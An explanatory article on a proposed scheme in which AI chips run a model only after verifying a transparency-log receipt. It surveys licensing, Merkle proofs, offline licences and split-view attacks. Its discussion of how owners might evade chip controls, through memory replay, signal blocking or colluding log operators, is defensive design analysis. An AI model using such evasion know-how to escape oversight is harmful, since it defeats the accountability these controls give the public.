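# AI chips that run models only after receiving a log receipt

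## What the proposal is and the parts it is made of

A log-receipt requirement is a proposed rule under which an AI chip runs a trained model only after checking cryptographic proof that this use of the model has been recorded in a log nobody can alter without detection. The chips are accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPUs, which data centres buy by the thousand for the large matrix calculations that AI consists of. The rule applies to inference, which means running a trained model to get output, rather than to training, which produces the model. It is mainly aimed at users powerful enough to have the ordinary records switched off.

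A security minister with access to a frontier model that lacks the public version's filters might ask it for a plan to stay in office after losing an election, and want no trace of the request. On an ordinary server, logging is done by software, and the minister's staff could turn it off for an hour. With receipt-checking chips, the staff would first have to send the log an entry recording the model, the account, the time and a fingerprint of the request, then give the log's reply, the receipt, to the chip along with the job. The chip starts the calculation only if the receipt is genuine and belongs to that job. The minister could still get the plan, but only by leaving an entry that a court or a parliamentary committee could find later.

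Insiders of this kind are a recognised worry. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on models that companies use internally, treats "privileged access" by individuals as a defining feature of internal deployment, and notes that the internal version of a model may have different safeguards and permissions from the one outsiders use. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on sabotage and subversion of AI models, recommends that developers adopt tamper-proof logging and insider-threat programmes. But tamper-proof logging only protects entries that reach the log, so it would not stop the minister's plan to send none.

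### Who turns away the unlogged request

The web has already dealt with a similar problem. When a browser opens a secure site, the site presents a certificate in which a certificate authority vouches that a given key belongs to a given domain. Authorities have sometimes issued certificates they should not have, and the domain's real owner had no good way to notice. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit certificates to public append-only logs, and domain owners watch the logs. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the technical specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, acknowledges that logs do not prevent a bad certificate and only make it detectable. It relies on browsers eventually rejecting unlogged certificates to make the logs complete, since authorities would then have little choice but to submit them. Browsers have since begun to do so. Chrome requires signed timestamps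 from two separate logs, or three if the certificate lasts more than 180 days, and the logs must have at least two different operators. A visitor to a site without these timestamps gets a full-page warning, according to Chromium's *Certificate Transparency*. DigiCert, a certificate authority that had kept some customers' certificates out of the logs on request, set 1 June 2026 as the date from which it would log every new public certificate.

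Here the visitor's browser does the rejecting, and the visitor benefits. Google's system for analysing data from users' devices works the same way. According to *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025), the device accepts a server's encryption key only with proof that a public log contains both the software that produced the key and the policy on who may use the data. In the minister's session, by contrast, the minister writes the request and the minister's staff hold the model, so nobody outside the room can withhold anything the session needs.

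*Making Decryption Accountable* (Ryan, 2017) addresses the same problem for encrypted messages. If one person holds both the ciphertext and the key, nobody can detect whether that person has decrypted the message, so the paper concludes that a hardware device has to guard the key. Similarly, if one person holds a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a chip that will run anything, nobody can detect whether that person has run the model. The proposal therefore puts the check in the chip, the only thing that person needs and cannot make.

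### What is inside the chip

An ordinary processor, called the host, loads the model's weights and the user's text into an accelerator's memory and starts the calculation. The accelerator runs firmware, low-level software that it loads at power-on, before any customer's program. Firmware is the obvious place for a receipt check, partly because a maker can change it on chips already sold. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that some governance functions may need only a change to firmware or drivers.

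The check relies on two cryptographic tools, the first of which is the public-key signature. The signer uses a secret private key to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can verify a signature, and nobody without the private key can feasibly forge one. A chip therefore needs no secret of its own to recognise a genuine message from a log, only the log's public key, stored in memory that the chip's owner cannot rewrite.

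The other is the hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one letter of the data changes the whole string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A hash can therefore stand in for a document without revealing it. The minister's log entry might hold only a hash of the request, and an investigator who later found the request on a laptop could show that it was the one. (The entry would also have to mix in a random value. Otherwise anyone could hash a few thousand likely requests and compare.)

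Secure boot protects the firmware. A small program that the maker fixes in read-only memory runs first and checks the firmware for the maker's signature. If the signature is missing or invalid, the chip does not start. A chip owner can write firmware without the receipt check but cannot sign it as the maker.

Attestation lets people outside the building check what the chip has loaded. The chip hashes its software as it loads, then signs the hashes with a key whose certificate leads back to the chip's maker. A regulator in another country can then compare the hashes with the expected values. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) adds that each signed report should include a nonce, a new number the regulator picks for that report, because otherwise the owner could replay an old one.

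The "TEEs" in that title are trusted execution environments, which are isolated areas of a processor. They keep code and data from the machine's administrator by encrypting memory or blocking access to it, and they can attest to what they run. In a receipt scheme, the server software that writes the log entries could run inside a TEE.

### Checking one entry in a log of eight

A transparency log is an append-only record, public or shared, that lets readers detect any change to its history. This makes it tamper-evident, which is weaker than tamper-resistant, because an operator may be able to alter an entry easily but will leave a trace. Most such logs use a Merkle tree to make changes detectable. The log hashes every entry, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash, the root, remains.

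Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so here is a toy rule. To join a left value L and a right value R, compute 7L + 3R and keep the remainder after dividing by 101. The rule has no security whatever (anyone could find other numbers that lead to the same root), but the procedure is the real one. Suppose eight entries, d0 to d7, have the hashes in the second row from the bottom:

```
                       71
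                 /            \
           48                      80
        /      \                /      \
     17          10           5          15
    /  \        /  \        /  \        /  \
  12    45     7    88    31    64    50    23
  d0    d1    d2    d3    d4    d5    d6    d7
```

The minister's session is entry d5. The chip needs the entry itself, from which it computes the hash 64. It also needs a checkpoint, which is the log's signed statement of its size and root at a given moment, here eight entries and root 71. Finally, it needs an inclusion proof, the short list of neighbouring hashes on the way up to the root, here 31, 15 and 48. The chip joins 31 and 64 to get 5, since 7 × 31 + 3 × 64 = 409, which leaves remainder 5. It joins 5 and 15 to get 80. It then joins 48 and 80 to get 71, since 7 × 48 + 3 × 80 = 576, which leaves remainder 71. This matches the signed root,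 so the entry is in the log. If the staff had doctored the entry so that its hash was 65, the same three steps would give 8, 0 and 33, and the chip would stop because 33 does not match the root.

Eight entries need three hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of a billion entries needs about thirty, which at 32 bytes each is less than a kilobyte. The toy example leaves out a step. Before hashing, Laurie and colleagues put one marker byte in front of each entry and a different one in front of each joined pair, so that nobody can pass off an inner node of the tree as a log entry.

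The tree also lets a reader check that the log has only grown. Someone who remembers only the root of the first four entries, 48, needs one more number, 80, to confirm that those entries are unchanged under the new root, 71. This is called a consistency proof. Witnesses, independent parties who add their own signatures to a log's checkpoints, verify a consistency proof before they sign.

A log receipt consists of an inclusion proof and the checkpoint it leads to. A device can check a receipt without contacting the log, as *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) points out, provided one trusts the operator with the signing key. Checking takes little computation. Glasklar Teknik's *Exploring transparency apps for the Tillitis TKey* describes work in progress on verifying such proofs on a small security device with 128 KiB of memory. Browsers require less than a full log receipt. Chrome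 looks for a signed timestamp, which agwa.name's *cas are issuing broken certificates again* also calls a receipt. The timestamp is a promise to add the certificate to the log, and a dishonest log operator could break that promise undetected if nobody checked.

### Recording, proving, permitting and refusing

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) sorts twenty ways of governing inference into monitoring, which produces evidence; verification, which shows that the evidence is true; and enforcement, which intervenes. This division is sensible, but for a receipt scheme enforcement must be split into permitting a use and refusing one. Discussions of chip governance tend to conflate these four jobs.

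Recording is the easiest part. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) specifies a certificate for every inference. The certificate contains a device identifier and hashes of the query, the response and the list of model weights. A security chip signs it, and each certificate links to the previous one. This improves on ordinary server logs, which the specification calls self-certifying because the organisation that writes them also controls the system that could alter them. However, the certificate procedure does not stop a model from running when nobody has requested a certificate.

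Gloria Z sketches inference software that must log metadata for every run and regularly append a summary to a tamper-evident log. Attestation would show an auditor that a deployment is running this software, but the chip may also have other deployments.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes operating licences for AI chips, in the form of a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. In a variant called an offline licence, a signed message allows one chip a fixed amount of work. Whoever issues the licences can refuse an applicant, whereas a log in the pure form of the receipt proposal accepts entries from everyone on the same terms. Ryan made the same distinction for decryption. The device guarantees only that users can detect decryptions, and separate access rules determine who may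 request them and when. Receipts therefore appeal to people who fear that a licensing office might abuse its power, but they don't stop a logged request for something terrible. In practice, a log operator could still shut out a customer, because ignoring that customer's submissions would in effect switch off their chips.

The hardware refuses to run when the licence or receipt is missing. CNAS describes a security module that blocks the chip from operating, and a receipt scheme would need something similar. An important design choice is what the module does when it can't tell whether a receipt is valid. Chrome stops enforcing its logging rule if a copy of the browser has gone 70 days without security updates or a fresh list of recognised logs. That is reasonable for a browser, because its user doesn't want to defeat the check. An accelerator with the same rule would run unlogged jobs for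 anyone willing to keep it off the network for 70 days. It would have to stop running jobs instead, so a long outage at the log would also halt honest customers' work.

### What people have built

Most of the parts are in commercial use. Transparency logs and signatures are widely used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Nvidia fuses keys into the H100 at manufacture, and that the chip has secure boot, attestation and a trusted execution environment. In 2024, CNAS judged that AI chips had some of the components its own design needed but lacked others, chiefly security strong enough to withstand an attacker with physical access to the chip.

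The missing part is accelerator firmware that ties a receipt to a particular job and will not run the job without one. Ansari's hardware survey rates both off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing as "requires R&D", its label for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. None of the twenty mechanisms in that survey or the twenty in *Beyond Training* is a chip that needs a log receipt before it runs a model. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have built one or published a full design.

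Two related designs come close to this proposal. One is CORDE, a working system built around an H100 and described in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026). CORDE keeps a user's data inside trusted execution environments until a log has committed an entry giving the exact contents to be released, the recipient and the reason. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which AI agents make frequent calls to outside services, this added 0.44% to the time per task. However, CORDE controls what leaves the system rather than whether the model runs, so a model inside it can run without a log entry as long as nothing derived from the user's data leaves. It also relies on users to check the attestation before they submit anything, and on the provider to avoid anything those users might notice. It was not designed for a case where a minister is the user and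 also controls the provider.

Ryan's device is closer in structure to the proposal. It holds a decryption key that never leaves it, and it remembers the last log root it accepted. Someone who wants a message decrypted enters the request in the log, then brings the device the new root, an inclusion proof for the request and a consistency proof from the old root to the new one. The device verifies both proofs, decrypts the message and stores the new root. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) analyses a version in which several trustees, instead of a single device, each hold a share of the key and use it only if the request is in the log. Ryan described the design only informally, with electronic voting, finance and state interception of messages in mind. Replacing "decrypt this message" with "run this model" gives most of the proposal. The substitution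 is difficult because a decryption request is a discrete object that a device can hash and look for in a log, whereas an accelerator receives a stream of unlabelled matrix calculations.

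## Chips that stop without a licence

Offline licensing avoids the problem of unlabelled calculations because the chip only counts how much work it does, whatever the work is for. The chip stops when its licence is used up. The method is called offline because the chip can check its licence without a network connection.

The idea came out of American export controls. In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers those controls, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it asked for technical mechanisms that might help enforce the rules. Smugglers were already evading them. In January 2024 the CNAS report, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposed operating licences, and a report by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, described much the same remedy, which it called "offline licensing". Under either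 scheme, a stolen or smuggled chip would work only until its current licence ran out. CNAS suggested starting with exports to countries where diversion was likely, using a firmware update that tied the chip's licence to the terms of the export licence.

O'Gara and colleagues describe RAND's scheme as having three parts: a licence that states an amount of work, a meter that counts the work done, and a throttling action that limits the chip once the count reaches that amount. The meter could count many things. Uses of the floating-point units indicate high-accuracy matrix multiplication, bytes moved to and from memory indicate the handling of weights and data, and traffic between chips indicates a job that several chips share. Energy and clock cycles show only how busy the chip is. The H100 already counts several of these quantities, according to Ansari's account of the RAND report. Reusing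 its counters would be the cheapest option, but Ansari judges it the weakest against a hostile owner, because the counters were designed for debugging and are exposed through firmware interfaces.

### A licence in a small file

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out the simplest version of the idea, one that a maker could add to existing chips through a firmware update. Each licence is a small file with three fields: the number of clock cycles it allows, the identity number of one particular chip, and a number of its own. (A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a chip's circuits.) The regulator signs the file with its private key. The chip then works through four steps:

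1. After secure boot, and again whenever an allowance runs out, the chip looks in its memory for an unused licence. It accepts one only if the file names this chip, the licence number is higher than any the chip has used before, the allowance is a sensible quantity (a negative number would fail), and the signature matches the regulator's public key.
2. If it finds no such licence, it sends an error message asking for one and refuses to compute anything.
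3. If it finds one, it writes the licence number into secure memory, adds the licensed cycles to its allowance, and starts normal work.
4. While it works, it counts the allowance down. At zero it halts and returns to the first step.

The firmware file contains the regulator's public key, so secure boot also stops an owner from replacing that key with their own.

The example licence in Petrie's paper allows 10^15 cycles. The paper gives no clock speed, but at 1.5 GHz, a plausible figure for a data-centre accelerator, the licence would last about 7.7 days. At 1 GHz it would last 11.6 days. An owner running 10,000 chips continuously at 1.5 GHz would use about 1,300 licences a day, so the requests would have to be automatic. Each chip could hold several licences in reserve to avoid stopping in the middle of a job.

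Clock cycles are a blunt measure, but they suited the purpose of switching chips on or off rather than regulating what they do. They closely track hours of use, which a regulation can easily specify, and every AI chip can count them. Chips also tend to contain more than one clock, so the firmware could compare their readings to detect tampering with one of them.

The harder problem is keeping a reliable record of which licences the chip has already used. If the firmware kept this list in ordinary flash memory, the owner could copy the memory, use a licence, write the old copy back and use the licence again. Signing the list would not prevent this, because the old copy would also have a valid signature. Petrie therefore suggests eFuses, microscopic links that a chip can burn but not restore. Each new licence would burn more of them, and writing back old memory would not reverse that.

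Fuses are scarce, however. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence burns one, then 100 fuses and licences of 7.7 days give a working life of 2.1 years. To last five years, the chip would need licences of about 18 days each, or three months each if it had only 20 spare fuses. The regulator can issue licences of any length, but a chip with a three-month licence may keep working for up to three months after the regulator decides to stop it.

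Restarts make the shortage worse. Under this design a chip loses whatever remains of its allowance when it powers off, because saving the remainder would require memory that the chip can rewrite and the owner cannot. A chip that restarts after one day loses the other 6.7 days and needs a new licence. Petrie proposes a different arrangement for chips without such memory. At every start the chip produces a request containing random data, which the owner sends to the regulator to sign. An old licence is then useless because it answers an old request, but every restart has to wait for the regulator's reply.

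The firmware design needs firmware verification with rollback protection and memory that the owner cannot easily modify, although the request-at-every-start arrangement relaxes the memory requirement. Secure boot alone would accept an old release that the maker signed before it added the licence check, so the chip also keeps a counter that only goes up and rejects any release with a lower version number. Petrie considers attestation, duplicate meters and tamper-evident packaging useful but not essential. He infers that Nvidia's H100 has both essential features because its product brief mentions secure boot and rollback protection. The brief does not state how much secure memory is free.

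Petrie estimated that it would take three months to develop a proof of concept in firmware and six months for a more robust version. Petrie reasoned that Nvidia had done something harder in 2021, when it restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics chips. That restriction had to recognise a particular kind of calculation, which a licence check does not need to do. Petrie called the estimate rough because the relevant details of the chips are not public, and there is still no working prototype to test it against.

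### Why the chip waits for permission

If chips run by default and a regulator has to send a signal to stop them when something goes wrong, the person running them could block the signal. That person controls the building, the cables and the power supply, and could unplug the network or put the machine in a room that blocks radio waves. If smugglers have moved the chip, the regulator may not know where to send the signal.

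A licensed chip stops unless it receives a licence, so an owner who blocks the regulator's messages only hastens the shutdown. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) calls this a "deadman's switch", after the handles on trains and machines that stop the motor when the operator lets go. The argument for stopping by default holds whenever a hostile owner has physical possession of the chip, including when the chip needs log receipts instead of licences.

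For the same reason, licensing can work at sites with no network. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a "pause button" for AI development, would have a national regulator or treaty body set quotas of arithmetic operations and deliver licences digitally or on physical media. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that chips verify licences locally and that owners renew them whenever a connection or a delivery is available.

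*5G CATS*, a scheme against chip trafficking published in November 2026, requires a chip to keep passing timed cryptographic challenges over a radio link. Each pass gives the chip a short-lived signed lease, and the chip computes only while it holds an unexpired one. A watchdog circuit in the chip's package lets the lease lapse if challenges stop arriving, so cutting the radio link stops the chip.

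In its predecessor, PowerCATS, a device that failed a check overwrote the key that decrypts its own start-up code, which disabled it permanently. Any time limit strict enough to be useful also rejects a few honest answers, so an honest chip would eventually have disabled itself. With leases, a chip that misses a round resumes work at the next one it passes. To catch a cheating chip that fails only some rounds, *5G CATS* counts misses over 1,000 rounds and flags any chip with nine or more. An honest chip that misses one round in a thousand would be flagged in about one in a million such windows, provided that its misses are independent. A network fault that delays many answers in a row would break that assumption.

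An outage at the licensing office would eventually stop honest customers' chips too, as a log outage would, and if somebody destroyed every copy of the signing key, the chips would never run again. Petrie recommends encrypted backups of the key in several countries or regions, licences that last for days, and emergency delivery by satellite or on hand-carried storage devices. Longer licences protect honest users better during an outage but also let dishonest users keep computing for longer. With the example licence of 10^15 cycles, a chip that had just loaded one could run for more than a week after the regulator refused to issue another.

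### Thousands of locks on one chip

A firmware check is a single point of failure, because defeating it once unlocks the whole chip. Petrie's embedded design of September 2025 spreads the check over thousands of small circuits called security blocks, which the maker builds into the silicon. Each block works independently. When it needs permission, it generates a nonce, which the chip's owner forwards to the licensing authority. The authority signs a licence for that nonce and sends it back. The block verifies the signature against a hardwired public key, then adds a set amount to its own allowance.

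The allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on, and each operation that the block permits reduces it by one. While the allowance is zero, the block stops a piece of logic that the chip needs. That logic might perform part of the chip's addition, or it might be a switch that sends packets of data left or right according to the first bit of their address. If enough of these switches stop working, data goes to the wrong place and the whole calculation comes out wrong.

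Most computer security favours the attacker, who has to succeed only once while the defender has to succeed every time. Petrie argues that scattering the locks reverses this, since an attacker would have to get past thousands of them without damaging the circuits around them. The paper says in one place that the attacker must defeat every block, and in another that a majority is enough. The number needed would depend on how well a model works despite a few faulty additions or misrouted packets, and Petrie reports no test of that.

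Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of the transistors on an H100. Each block's signature circuit needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random-number generator needs far fewer; one published design uses 70. The paper rounds the whole block up to 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks come to 400 million of the H100's 80 billion. They would take up the same share of the chip's area only if engineers can pack them as densely as the circuits around them. Petrie expects the physical layout to be the main difficulty, since thousands of extra circuits have to fit among others with strict timing.

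Replay and scarce fuses are no longer problems. A 128-bit nonce can take about 3.4 × 10^38 values. Petrie estimates the chance that a new nonce matches any previously licensed one at about 10^-25, based on 36 × 10^12 past licences. The stated assumptions (a thousand blocks on each of a million chips, two licences a day, five years) give only 3.65 × 10^12, about a tenth as many. The printed total fits 10,000 blocks per chip, the number used in the area estimate. With either total, the chance is negligible as long as the random numbers really are random.

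Traffic is a more practical concern. Ten thousand 16-byte nonces come to 160 kilobytes per chip at every renewal. Petrie mentions about 10 kilobytes, which is closer to what a thousand blocks would produce. The amount is still small, but operators of sealed data centres dislike letting any unexplained data out, and random numbers are hard to inspect for smuggled information.

With 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two renewals a day, the authority would also have to sign 20 billion licences daily, or about 230,000 every second. It could reduce the load by combining many nonces into a Merkle tree, like the one in a transparency log, and signing only the root. Each block would then check a short inclusion proof as well as a signature, which would require some extra circuitry. Petrie does not discuss this option.

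A flaw in the signature method or random-number generator would affect every identical block. Petrie therefore suggests putting several kinds of block on the same chip. Some would replace the random number with a block identifier and a counter stored in antifuses, which are links that a chip can close once and never reopen. Daily licences over five years would need about 2,000 antifuses per block. Other blocks would share secret keys with the authority and so avoid public-key signatures, which quantum computers may one day break. A third kind would use no cryptography, only a large store of secret bits that the authority reveals a few at a time.

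### Slowing the chip down, and Intel's paid features

Ansari reports that in RAND's version, a chip whose licence has expired keeps running at 1% of its normal performance. This is less disruptive than a full stop for an honest owner whose renewal is late. It also prevents training almost as well, because a run that takes a month at full speed would take more than eight years.

Inference is different because a single request is much smaller. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens (word fragments) a second, and the minister's plan for staying in office runs to 4,000 tokens. The model finishes the plan in 80 seconds at full speed, or in about two and a quarter hours if the cap slows inference in proportion. Generating 100,000 tokens of reasoning first would add a little over two days. A minister could wait that long, so a rule about inference cannot rely on a 1% fallback.

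Exemptions for small jobs raise the same difficulty. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee processor, a second processor that sits beside the accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure and can enforce rules on it. One rule would require a licence only for computations above some threshold. Another would fix a list of workloads that no authority could forbid. Both are sensible protections against an overbearing licensor and would suit a regime concerned with very large training runs, but a threshold high enough to spare small users would also exempt the minister's session.

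Intel has already sold commercial processors with licensing and metering built in. Under a scheme called Intel On Demand, some features of its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors stayed locked until the customer paid. According to TechSpot, customers could pay once to unlock everything permanently or choose a metered plan that charged by use. The locked features included accelerators for moving and analysing data, and Software Guard Extensions, Intel's own trusted execution environment. The Linux kernel gained a driver for the scheme, and Phoronix's *Intel On Demand Driver Ready To Activate Your Licensed CPU Features* describes later work on the driver to let software read the processor's meter certificates.

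Intel On Demand is only a limited precedent for AI chips. It locked optional features, while the rest of the processor worked without a licence. Its customers were businesses that could do without a feature they did not want to pay for, which is a much milder test than a government or smuggler determined to use a chip. Intel also appears to have dropped the scheme before April 2026, when Ansari repeated RAND's description of it as commercially viable. It was unpopular and is missing from the newer Xeon 6 processors, according to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*, and Intel's public code repository for it has accepted no changes since 10 November 2025.

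### A budget with an expiry date

A licence that only counts cycles has no expiry date, so an owner could request more licences than its chips needed, store the extras, and use them long after the regulator had stopped issuing new ones. An expiry date would fix this, but the chip would then need the current time, which it would normally get from a machine the owner controls. A trustworthy clock on the chip would be another component to protect. A cycle counter doesn't need the time because it measures only what the chip itself has done.

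*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) combines the two limits for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Its licence has four parts: the identity of a model, a compute budget, a start and end time, and a policy. The device halts when the budget runs out or the end time passes. The budget must be in a unit that hardware can meter, such as arithmetic operations, tokens, running time or calls to outside tools. A separate guarantee processor holds a maximum that no licence can exceed.

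The decision to issue the licence is slow and happens off the chip, perhaps once per licence period, while the chip itself enforces the budget at every inference. Chandra and colleagues insist on this separation because an agent that had to contact the authority for each answer would stop whenever the connection did. A system that requires a receipt for every use of a model must deal with this problem.

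They also replace the licensing office with a process closer to an election. People whom the agent affects spend a special currency for or against letting it run. The mechanism adds the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the result, so many small supporters count for more than one rich one. For example, five supporters who contribute 4 units each score (5 × 2)² = 100, whereas a single opponent who spends 36 units scores 36. The agent may then run if it also meets the safety limits and the required margin of support. However, the chip checks only a signature, not the vote, so whoever holds the signing key ultimately decides whether the agent runs. Chandra and colleagues therefore suggest splitting the key among several representatives. Petrie and colleagues make a similar suggestion for international agreements, in which several governments would have to approve certain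 uses of the chips.

### What a licence does not record

The regulator in Petrie's firmware scheme would know which chips had received licences and how many cycles each licence allowed. It could also ask applicants for the owner's name, the chips' location and their intended use. But nothing on the chip compares the stated use with the real one, and the cycle counter could not do so because it falls at the same rate whatever the chip is running.

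A ministry could easily get licences for its own chips. If the minister's request kept a chip busy for a full minute at 1.5 GHz, it would use 9 × 10^10 of the 10^15 cycles in one licence, or about 0.009%. An investigator who obtained the meter readings would learn only that the chip had been on for that minute and every other minute that week.

A more detailed licence only partly closes the gap. Under the scheme of Chandra and colleagues, hardware could attest that a particular model ran and how much compute it used. They stress that the hardware could not establish whether the result was harmful, which would take an audit or something like a court. In the minister's case, the attestation would confirm that the licensed model ran within its budget and before its expiry date.

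*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) goes further with "workload approval", in which an outside verifier approves each job in advance and the chip runs it only with a valid signature. This would tie each signature to a particular job. But the verifier would probably need substantial access to the developer's algorithms, and someone would have to decide whether to allow each job. In a ministry's data centre, that person might well report to the minister. Approvals also leave a lasting record only if the approver keeps one, and nothing in the scheme prevents the approver from deleting it.

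Petrie mentions both problems in the closing discussion of the embedded design but leaves them to future work. Petrie suggests that licences might one day permit only certain weights or approved workloads, and that the blocks might produce a distributed audit log in which each one attests to the computations it has allowed. The blocks in the paper keep no record of the work they permit except an allowance, which resets to zero when the chip is turned off and on again.

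## Replacing the licence with a log receipt

A receipt scheme could keep most of the design of a licensed chip, including the public key in the firmware and the rule that nothing starts without a valid signature. The log operator would sign a receipt in place of a licence, which an authority can refuse to grant. By signing, the operator would confirm only that an entry exists at a certain position in the log, without judging whether the use is a good one.

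*RFC 9943*, an internet standard by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues for logs of signed statements about software and other goods, defines receipts in this sense. It also defines a "registration policy", the condition a log applies before it accepts a statement. Such a policy can turn a receipt into a licence. Anyone may submit a certificate to a certificate log, but Laurie and colleagues require it to lead back to an authority the log recognises, to stop people flooding the log with junk. Microsoft runs a log of software-signing events whose policies can restrict who may submit, so its receipts also certify that an item passed the service's trust checks. If a log of AI use accepted entries only from approved customers, its receipts would in effect be licences.

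Some rules would be harmless, such as a standard format, a size limit or a small fee. Requiring customers to identify themselves is harder. Investigators have little use for an entry they cannot trace to an account, but an operator who can read the account name can turn that customer away. The name could be encrypted with a key held by a court, since Birkholz and colleagues allow a log to store statements its operator cannot read. The operator would still see who paid and which network address the entry came from, so it would also help if chips accepted receipts from several unrelated logs. A customer turned away by one could then use another.

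### What the chip would check

Nobody appears to have published the full check for an AI chip, but existing log formats and Ryan's decryption device suggest most of it. Suppose the minister's staff want to run one job. The chip generates a nonce and holds it in memory. The staff's server then writes an entry containing the nonce, the chip's identity number, the account, a hash of the model's weights and a hash of the job, meaning the request and settings such as the maximum length of the answer. The log operator adds the entry to the tree, signs a new checkpoint and collects the witnesses' signatures on it. The server hands all this to the chip with the job, and the chip works through five steps:

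1. It hashes the job in its own memory and compares the result with the hash in the entry. Otherwise a receipt for a harmless request could start a different one. It checks the weights in the same way, but only when the server loads them, since hashing hundreds of gigabytes for every request would take longer than answering it.
2. It compares the nonce and identity number in the entry with its own, then erases the nonce.
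3. It hashes the entry and joins the result with the hashes in the inclusion proof, one after another, until it has a root.
4. It compares this root with the one in the checkpoint and verifies the log's signature.
5. It counts the valid signatures from a list of witnesses in its firmware and requires a minimum number, say four out of five.

If every step succeeds, the chip runs that job once. If any step fails, it runs nothing.

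In step 3 the chip uses the entry's position to determine which side each neighbouring hash goes on. The minister's entry in the toy log was d5, and 5 is 101 in binary. Reading from the right, a 1 puts the neighbour on the left and a 0 puts it on the right, so 31 goes on the left, 15 on the right and 48 on the left. Laurie and colleagues also have the verifier reject any position at or beyond the stated size of the log. Microsoft leaves the root out of its receipts, so the verifier has to rebuild it before checking the signature. This prevents a bug where software verifies the signature on a root that came with the receipt but never compares that root with the proof. Chip firmware could do the same without any overhead.

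In a log of 2^30 entries (a little over a billion), an inclusion proof is 960 bytes, made up of 30 hashes of 32 bytes each. The software package *proof* (2026), which defines a container for such proofs, adds an 8-byte entry number, the checkpoint and an optional field for other data. In the format specified by *tlog cosignature*, each witness adds a 64-byte signature and an 8-byte timestamp. With four witnesses, the whole receipt is between one and two kilobytes.

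That total would grow if the log followed *tlog checkpoint*, a companion specification that recommends signing with ML-DSA-44, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. An ML-DSA-44 signature takes 2,420 bytes. If the log and four witnesses used it, their signatures would take 12,100 bytes, more than twelve times the size of the proof. The chip could still easily receive that much data, although its firmware would need code for the new scheme.

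The nonce in step 2 prevents the staff from logging one request and running it a thousand times, or on a thousand chips. It also ensures that the receipt is fresh, because nobody could have written the log entry before the chip produced the nonce. The chip therefore needs neither a clock nor the fuses that Petrie's firmware used to remember old licences. The nonce disappears when the power goes off, and any receipt issued for it stops working. A large model runs across many chips, each holding a slice of the weights, so the entry would have to include a nonce from every chip, or one chip would have to check the receipt for the rest and become the obvious target for attackers.

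### Why a promise to log is not enough

Certificate logs usually issue a signed timestamp before adding the certificate to the tree, and many have allowed up to 24 hours to add it. The timestamp is evidence that the certificate was submitted. Anyone who has seen it can later ask the log for an inclusion proof, and failure to supply one is evidence that the log did not add the certificate. Laurie and colleagues chose this arrangement so that browsers would not have to wait on a slow or broken network connection.

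On the web, a site shows its certificate and timestamps to every visitor, so many people could in principle ask for proof that the certificate was logged. In the ministry, only the staff's server and the chip would have the timestamp. If the log operator colluded with the minister, or lost the entry in a crash, nobody with a reason to complain would have the timestamp as evidence. The chip should therefore accept only proof that the entry is already in the log.

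Other software already requires such proof. According to Barisani's *Armored Witness*, the command-line tool for the Go programming language checks inclusion and consistency proofs before it records the checksum of a new software module. Version 2 of Certificate Transparency also lets a website send an inclusion proof alongside its timestamp. However, a chip that required proof might have to wait for it, because Microsoft's service may acknowledge a submission immediately but produce the receipt only after it finishes processing. The chip would sit idle in between, at least for that job.

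### One log, two histories

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree with a given root, but not that anyone else has seen that root. Suppose the log operator is helping the minister and keeps two versions of the toy log, each with eight entries. In one, d5 records the minister's session and the root is 71. In the other, the operator has replaced d5 with a harmless entry whose hash is 65, which makes the root 33. The operator signs both, gives the first to the chip and publishes the second. The chip's first four checks succeed. Birkholz and colleagues call this equivocation, and it is also known as a split view. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not prevent it, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

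An operator that signs two checkpoints with the same size but different roots can be caught by anyone who holds both. Readers on the internet can compare the checkpoints they receive, but a chip in a locked room can't, because every message reaches it through the people with something to hide. The chip could remember the last root, as Ryan's device does, but this only guarantees that its own version of history never changes. The operator may have been showing that version to this chip alone since it was first switched on.

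Witnesses compare checkpoints in advance, so the chip only has to count their signatures. Under the specification *tlog witness*, the log sends each new checkpoint to its witnesses with a consistency proof. A witness checks the proof against the latest checkpoint it has recorded for that log, then returns a timestamped signature. A witness that has signed root 71 for eight entries will not sign root 33 for eight entries, or any later tree that extends it. Running a witness takes few resources because it has to store only one checkpoint per log.

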